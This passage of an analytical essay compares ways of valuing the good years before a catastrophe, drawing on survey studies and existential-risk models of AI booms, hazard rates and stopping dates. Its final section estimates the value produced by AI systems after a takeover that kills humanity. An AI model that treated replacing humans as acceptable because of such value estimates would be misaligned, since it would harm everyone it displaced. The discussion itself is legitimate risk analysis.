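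In the running example, whether the first or second difference is larger depends on whose losses count. People alive in year 50 have 400 units ahead of them. A catastrophe that killed 80% of them would destroy 320 of those units, and killing the rest would destroy the other 80. If only their losses count, the first difference is four times as large as the second. On the total view, the second is far larger, because a near-extinction followed by full recovery within a century would destroy less than 1,000 units, while extinction would destroy 99,500.

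Most people's answers fitted the first calculation. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad in a British sample of 1,251 people and an American sample of 855. A different group answered each version.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
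| Kills people, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, with a utopian future for any survivors | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term unless something draws their attention to it. The American result for sterilisation was not statistically significant, but the rest of the pattern held in both countries. Among 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 86% of those who ranked the basic version in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

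These answers suggest that first reactions to extinction are a poor guide to considered views. In both countries, people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues call this result suggestive and say that the role of cognitive ability needs more research. However, the reminder to consider the long-term consequences may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

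The utopia version also changed two things at once. People read that survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future, and that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture forever. Someone who then found extinction uniquely bad may have been thinking of the good years that would be lost, as on the total view, or of the failure to conserve what people had already made, as on Masny's view.

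More recent surveys are similarly ambiguous. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% to 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than 10% thought it would be good. Americans gave the loss of all human progress as one of the strongest reasons it would be bad. They might have meant that past achievements would be gone, that progress would stop, or that the progress so far would have been for nothing. Only the last meaning lowers the value of the 500 units.

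People's priorities are also a risky guide to the value they place on the future. The median American in one of these samples put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. In an experiment with 568 people, Coleman and colleagues gave half of them 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning and told them to apply it. The trained group's priorities were the same as the untrained group's. The trained group may have failed to apply the lesson to extinction, they may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or their priorities may never have depended on a calculation.

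Coleman and colleagues collected these answers between 2022 and 2024, and mentioned AI only as one possible cause, along with others such as nuclear war and asteroids. Neither they nor Schubert and colleagues asked whether extinction after a long golden age would be better or worse than extinction now. A direct study could describe survival to one group and late loss to another. Both groups would rate only the first fifty years, once for how happy people were and once for how much those years were worth. The happiness ratings should match, because people lived equally well in both histories. If they did, but the late-loss group rated the years as worth less and still did so after reading both histories, defenders of shape views would have much better evidence than either Jen's or Alex's case provides.

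## How much the choice of count changes estimates of AI catastrophe

Surveys don't yet show whether an estimator should give less value to the good years before a catastrophe, but she can calculate how much that choice changes her estimate. In the three histories, the cumulative and survival-only counts differed by 150 units out of 60,150. That example assumed survivors would be safe for 10,000 years. Many models of existential risk instead assume a hazard that never goes away, and in those models the choice of count can determine almost the whole estimate.

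### A constant risk in every century

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

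V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Suppose an intervention removes this century's risk and leaves the risk in every later century unchanged. Without it, humanity has a 1 − r chance of getting this century's value, v, and then facing the same prospect again, so the expected value is V = (1 − r)(v + V). With it, the expected value is v + V. The intervention therefore adds r(v + V), which equals v because v + V = v/r. An intervention that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f adds fv.

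The expected value of her work does not depend on the size of the risk. At 20%, she has a one-in-five chance of saving five centuries, and at 1%, she has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a hundred, so the expected gain is one century in both cases. A higher risk makes her work more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but it also shortens the expected future that she would save.

Under the survival-only count, every possible future scores zero if the risk never falls, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is zero. This is true whether the risk is 20% or 0.1% a century. Removing this century's risk would therefore add nothing. An estimator could avoid these zeros by stopping the count at some date, such as the year 3000, but her answer would depend on the date she picked.

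Thorstad uses the model to argue against the common belief that reducing existential risk matters more when the risk is higher. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, he considers an action that lowers this century's risk by one trillionth. The action is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more. If we compare equal percentage-point reductions instead of equal fractions, a reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth v/(100r), which is a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%.

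If the future is better than the present, all these figures rise, but the pessimist's stay fairly low. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the century's number, the same cut is worth 4.5v at the higher risk and 49,950v at the lower. If value doesn't grow, even lowering the risk by a tenth in every century, forever, is worth only five-ninths of a century when the risk starts at 20%.

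Thorstad's modest figure of v, the value of one century, depends on the total view, which he accepts for the sake of argument. A catastrophe will sooner or later follow that century, so someone who thinks a later catastrophe cancels the worth of what came before can't say that saving the century is worth even v.

### Whether the danger passes

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired dangerous technologies before learning to manage them, and the risk will fall to a very low level if we get through the next few centuries. Let N be the number of perilous centuries, and V_safe the value of a future in which the danger has passed. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

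fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V_safe

The first term covers centuries lived at the perilous level of risk and is never more than fv. The second covers the chance of reaching safety. This table gives the value of a 10% cut when the perilous risk is 20% a century and the later risk is 0.1%, and the share of that value that comes from the first term.

| Perilous centuries | Value of a 10% cut | Share from the first term |
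|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.0v | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.4v | 26% |
| 50 | 0.1v | over 99% |

An estimator can ignore the good that people enjoy during a short period of danger, as Forethought does when it sets aside the years before 2100. But if the danger lasts a long time, that good is nearly all the value there will be. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of the coming year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he should try to enjoy the time he has.

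Thorstad doubts that the "time of perils", the current period of high risk, will be short. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and it will presumably become more powerful. Some of them expect humanity to become wiser or more united, but he thinks neither would reduce the risk enough. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as they do, and at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. The pessimists' argument requires risk to fall by far more than a factor of twenty. Thorstad sets aside the argument most relevant here, that a well-run superintelligence might itself end the time of perils.

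In Muñoz Morán's yearly model, a safety measure can last for any length of time. In one worked case, humanity has a one-in-five chance of going extinct over the next hundred years, and after that the risk falls to 0.01% a year. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now. Only about half a year of that comes from the dangerous century, and the rest from the safer period after it.

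Other assumptions change the estimates more than the choice of count does. In Muñoz Morán's results, a measure that cuts the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level for five years is worth about four hours of the present world if the risk is constant, and about three days if there is a time of perils. If there is a time of perils and the value of each year also grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled the stars, the measure is worth 54,600 years. Adding a second dangerous period after the first lowers these time-of-perils values by only about a fifth.

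### An AI boom with a continuing hazard

Most of these figures concern a world whose value per year changes slowly. The case that opened this inquiry is different, because AI raises both the value of each year and the chance that there won't be another. Suppose that without advanced AI humanity would have 1 unit of value a year for 100 safe years, or 100 units. With AI, it would have 5 units a year for as long as it survived, at a continuous hazard rate of 4% a year. The chance of reaching year t is e^(−0.04t), so the cumulative count over the same century is

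∫₀^100 5e^(−0.04t) dt = 125 × (1 − e^(−4)) ≈ 122.7

Humanity has a 1.8% chance of surviving all 100 years. Under the survival-only count, the expected value is that chance times the 500 units of a full century, or 9.2 units.

So the AI path is 23% better than the safe path on one count and more than 90% worse on the other, although both counts use the same probabilities and the same quality of life each year. The table adds two variants. In the first, both paths can last up to 10,000 years. The second includes only people alive today, who have 40 years left on average, and its survival-only count gives zero to any life that the catastrophe cuts short.

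| | Safe path | AI, cumulative count | AI, survival-only count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 years | 100 | 122.7 | 9.2 |
| Up to 10,000 years | 10,000 | 125 | almost 0 |
| People alive today | 40 | 87.5 | 32.4 |

Over 10,000 years, the safe path is worth 80 times as much as the boom on the cumulative count, so counting the good years at full value does not make an estimator reckless. This count favours the boom only if she thinks humanity has little time left anyway, or if she leaves out most of the people who would live in that time. With these numbers, the safe path overtakes the boom once both can last more than about 124 years.

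The hazard rate at which the two paths are equally good also depends on the count. Over 100 years, AI is worth the risk if the hazard is below 4.97% a year on the cumulative count, or below 1.61% on the survival-only count. Between those rates, the choice of count determines whether AI is worth the risk. Over 10,000 years, both limits are a hundred times lower, at about 0.05% and 0.016%, and the first is still three times the second. In the three histories, a longer future made the gap between the counts negligible because humanity was safe after year 50. When the hazard continues, a longer future only lowers the range of hazards where the choice of count matters.

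More generally, let x be the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years. If each year is equally good, the cumulative count is larger than the survival-only count by a factor of

(e^x − 1)/x

The factor is 1.05 when x is 0.1, 1.7 when x is 1, and 13.4 when x is 4, its value in the AI case. An estimator can use either count if she thinks catastrophe is unlikely over the whole period she is considering, but she has to choose between them if she thinks it is more likely than not.

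The length of a model's periods also matters. Thorstad's formula adds nothing for the century in which humanity goes extinct, even if extinction comes in the century's last year. This makes little difference when the risk is low. But a hazard of 4% a year is a risk of 98% a century, and with 500 units in a full century the formula gives 9.3 units for the whole future, when the true figure is 125. An estimator who believes that past happiness keeps its worth can therefore end up very close to a survival-only count by dividing time into centuries. If she credited the fatal century in full, she would get 509 units, which is far too high. Yearly periods give 122.5, which is close enough.

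The boom also easily loses its advantage over a 100-year safe path if a later loss lowers the worth of what came before. The penalty for falling subtracts L for each unit by which the yearly level drops at the end, so the AI path loses 5L and the safe path loses L. The safe path becomes better once L exceeds about 5.7 years, so someone who gives endings even slight weight would refuse this boom. In the three histories, by contrast, L had to exceed 55 years before late loss was worse than immediate extinction.

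### A single risk when AI arrives

The danger may come only with the arrival of AI, rather than continuing for as long as people use it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the first a step risk and the second a state risk. His recent paper on timing places nearly all the danger at launch, whereas Jones models a risk in every year of use.

A probability of catastrophe doesn't show whether the danger comes only when AI arrives or continues afterwards. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, which Thorstad quotes as typical of pessimists. This estimate covers every cause and predates today's AI systems, but we can still use it here. If we treat it as the chance that AI kills everyone on arrival, humanity has a five-in-six chance of getting 5 units a year from then on. If we instead spread it evenly over eighty years and let the hazard continue,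 the risk is about 0.23% a year.

| One in six as | 100 years, cumulative | 100 years, survival-only | 10,000 years, cumulative | 10,000 years, survival-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single risk on arrival | 417 | 417 | 41,667 | 41,667 |
| A continuing hazard | 447 | 398 | 2,194 | almost 0 |

Over a century, the reading of the estimate and the choice of count make little difference, and AI is worth far more than the safe path's 100 units. Over 10,000 years, the safe path is worth 10,000 units, and AI is worth four times that if the risk comes once but less than a quarter of it if the risk continues. An estimator with a long time horizon should therefore find out which kind of risk her experts had in mind before she worries about their exact percentages.

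With a single risk, value realised before AI arrives usually cancels out when we compare outcomes with and without a measure that reduces the risk. Suppose AI will arrive in year 50 whatever we do, and people have 1 unit of value a year until then and, if they survive, 5 units a year for the next fifty years. A measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe on arrival from 20% to 15% is then worth 5% of 250 units, or 12.5. The survival-only count overstates the gain as 15 units because it also includes 5% of the 50 units realised before AI arrives.

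The earlier period no longer cancels if its length differs between the options. Suppose the end date is year 100 and an immediate launch carries a 50% risk of catastrophe. Launching now has an expected value of 250 units. Waiting until year 50 gives people 50 units for certain and then a chance of 250 more, so waiting is better if the risk has fallen below 20% by then. The survival-only count gives those 50 units no value if the launch fails, so waiting is better only if the risk falls below about 17%. Scoring catastrophe at zero therefore favours launching sooner here, even though it may sound cautious.

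The options may also differ in how good the earlier period is. Suppose AI still arrives in year 50 with a 20% risk, but developing weaker systems quickly would double the value of the fifty years before it and raise the risk to 25%. People would gain 50 units and lose an expected 12.5. If the good future after AI lasted until year 10,000, they would still gain 50 but lose an expected 2,490 or so.

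### When to switch the AI off

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks under what conditions society should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI. In his simplest model, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years and then switch it off. According to Markus Academy, this result assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing.

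A short formula reproduces the published figures. Let T be the number of years for which the AI runs, with growth of 10% a year and a hazard of 1%, and let a year of life at today's consumption be worth 6 on a scale where each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7. Then multiply the chance of surviving the T years by the value of a year afterwards:

W(T) = e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

W is 6 if society never runs the AI, and it peaks at 6.7 when T is 40. By then a year is worth 10, and the chance that everyone has died is one in three. If the hazard is 2% a year, W falls from the start, so it is best never to run the AI. Both results match Jones's.

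The formula leaves out the 40 years of the boom, which people enjoy even if they die at the end. Adding those years doesn't change the best stopping date, provided that humanity's end date is fixed and later than year 40. Running the AI for one more year makes every later year better by 0.1 but loses an expected 1% of those later years. The gain and the expected loss are equal once a year is worth 10. The good years already lived are in neither quantity, so they drop out of the decision, as P did in the cancellation argument.

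The survival-only count does change the best date to stop running the AI. If humanity's time ends in year 100 and the count gives all years before a catastrophe zero value, the best plan is to stop after about 21 years. The planner would stop to protect value already realised, although no catastrophe can take that value away. If she restarted her count at that point, leaving out the first 21 years, she would keep running the AI. If humanity's time instead ends in year 10,000, the boom is such a small part of history that she would stop just before year 40.

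Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing AI. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. The code had returned choices that were better than similar ones but not the best available. Corrected code found that a pause was optimal in some cases where the published table showed none. This programming error shows that such a calculation can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the value assigned to the past.

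### Science, growth and an earlier end

The most thorough attempt to weigh earlier benefits against a later catastrophe is Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), which concerns engineered viruses. Clancy focuses on biology partly because academic institutions still do most of its basic research, whereas companies drive progress in AI. The paper compares the world as it is with one in which science pauses for a year. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it also brings forward the date when terrorists could design a pandemic.

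Clancy finds that if pandemics kill people without ending civilisation, science is worth accelerating unless the new dangers raise everyone's yearly risk of death by more than about 0.13% to 0.15%. Forecasts from a tournament are well below that. Its 170 participants, half of them experts in the relevant fields and half "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated their answers over many hours.

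The choice of count is harder when the catastrophe is extinction. Clancy counts the welfare of every year people live, including the years before an extinction, and adds a separate term for the era after today's trends no longer hold. He measures that era's value in years of the present world's total welfare. The table gives the value of that era at which a year of science does as much harm as good.

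| Forecasters | Yearly extinction risk | Break-even value of the later era |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | about 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | about 95 to 470 years |

The lower figure in each row comes from a more realistic model of health, in which medical gains shrink over time. Under that model and the superforecasters' risk estimate, a year of science is worth roughly 3% of one year of the world's welfare. A 1 in 625,000 risk can outweigh that only if an enormous future is at stake.

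In this model, choosing between the cumulative and survival-only counts hardly changes the value counted for the period before the later era. Even at the experts' rate, the chance of extinction over a century is about 2%, and the two counts differ by about 1%. The estimate depends almost entirely on which forecasters are right and how much the later era is worth. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He also points out that someone who gives humanity a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the galaxy for billions of years would have to worry about risks far smaller than the superforecasters' estimate.

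Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a 2020 model that he later developed with Philip Trammell, finds a case for faster growth even though growth creates danger. Society divides its workers between producing goods and producing safety. The yearly risk rises with the amount of goods and falls with the amount of safety:

δₜ = δ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

Here C is consumption, H is safety, and the other terms are constants. As people get richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. So they move workers and research into safety, and under some conditions the risk eventually falls towards zero. If growth gets them to that point sooner, it can lower the total risk even if it raises the annual risk until then. For example, a 1% annual risk for 30 years leaves a 74% chance of survival, while a 0.5% annual risk for 100 years leaves a 61% chance.

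Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several doubts. The dangers that most worry pessimists, such as rogue AI, come from new technology, not consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the earth could also deflect them towards it. The result also assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, but every country would prefer the others to pay for safety.

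These models ask whether progress changes the chance of survival. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by Toby Ord, asks what happens if it changes only the timing. He imagines moving all of civilisation's progress forward by one year, so that people reach every later stage a year sooner. If humanity ends at a fixed date τ, perhaps because an asteroid hits the earth, people skip a year at the present level and gain one at the final level:

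change in value = ∫_τ^(τ+1) v(t) dt − ∫₀^1 v(t) dt

If progress also brings the end a year nearer, the first term is zero and people lose a year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner, but hears the same music minus one song.

With a level of 1 now and 10 at the end, advancing progress by a year gains 9 units if the date of the end is independent of progress, and loses 1 if the end also comes a year sooner. Advancing progress is therefore worthwhile if the first case has more than a one-in-ten chance of being true. Ord doesn't say which case is more likely. A catastrophe caused by AI would fall under the second, because people who build the dangerous system a year sooner also die a year sooner.

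The lost year in Ord's argument is a good year in a history that ends in catastrophe. On the survival-only count, that history scores zero with or without the year, so bringing the catastrophe forward would lose no value. His case against hurrying towards a dangerous invention therefore depends on good years keeping their value after a catastrophe, and on the present year being good. If factory farming makes the world's total welfare negative today, as some people think, and progress would end factory farming, then skipping a year is a gain.

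### Resources saved for later

All of these calculations assume that people enjoy what they have as they go along. In his chapter on humanity's long-term trajectory, Ord mentions the suggestion that a technologically advanced civilisation might instead gather energy and matter early and use them much later, when the universe is colder and the same energy can do more. He thinks a small change to his framework would cover this, with the curve showing the flow of new resources instead of the flow of value. MacAskill, in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, an online discussion of the chapter, replies that this would change the framework considerably. For example, speeding everything up lowers the total value if it gives people fewer years to enjoy, but not if they just collect a fixed amount of resources faster.

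The difference is crucial when a catastrophe comes, because saved resources are not yet realised value. Ord explains in another comment in the same discussion that his curves show when people enjoy a benefit, not when they secure it. If we set up a stable utopia in year 100, that year's achievement is immensely important, but its value comes in the years that follow.

In the AI case, suppose people enjoy half of their 5 units a year and save the other half until year 100. They can expect to enjoy about 61 units along the way. The savings would total 250 units, but people have only a 1.8% chance of living to use them, so their expected value is 4.6 units. Saving makes sense only if each unit is at least 13.4 times as useful in year 100 as when people set it aside.

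That number, 13.4, is also the ratio of the cumulative count to the survival-only count in this case. The survival-only count would be exactly right if people saved everything until the end of the century, because they would then enjoy all of it if they survived and none of it otherwise. Someone who scores catastrophe at zero is treating the good decades as if all their value arrived on the last day. That may be reasonable for a civilisation storing energy until the universe cools, but not for cures that have already saved lives or meals that people have already eaten.

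### Value after an AI takeover

The estimates so far also assume that value stops when humanity ends. MacAskill points out that it is unclear what counts as humanity, which might include a species that we evolve into, copies of human minds running on computers, or AI systems that share our aims. AI systems that don't share our aims could still produce something good or bad after we are gone. He also suggests that someone could reasonably think it 90% likely that another species capable of technology would evolve on earth if humans died out.

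In Ord's framework, the curve falls to zero when humanity goes extinct. He says he wants it to measure the value we affect through our choices, and that a curve that ends with us is easier to analyse. He accepts that it could instead continue after our extinction. AI seems to require this, because if we build the systems that replace us, what they do is a consequence of our choices.

Let a be the value per year that AI systems produce after the catastrophe, on the scale where the present world produces 1. In the AI case over 100 years, humans survive for 24.5 years on average, which leaves 75.5 years for the systems:

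V = 122.7 + 75.5a

If a is 1, the AI path is worth about 198 units. If the systems create so much suffering that a is −1, it is worth 47, and the safe path is better. The two paths have equal value when a is about −0.3.

Over 10,000 years, the formula becomes 125 + 9,975a, and what the systems do outweighs everything that humans enjoyed before them. If a is 0.99 or more, the AI path is at least as good as 10,000 safe years of human life. If a is 0.1, that path is worth about 1,120 units, nearly nine times the value of the boom. An estimator would need to judge whether such systems can have experiences, whether those experiences would be good, and whether the systems' happiness could make up for killing everyone. Many people would deny that it could, however large a was.

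MacAskill concludes from the negative values that even if we fail to build AI that shares our aims, we can still affect how bad the result is, because a system that promotes suffering is much worse than one that promotes something worthless. Both outcomes score zero on the survival-only count, so it gives no reason to prefer either.
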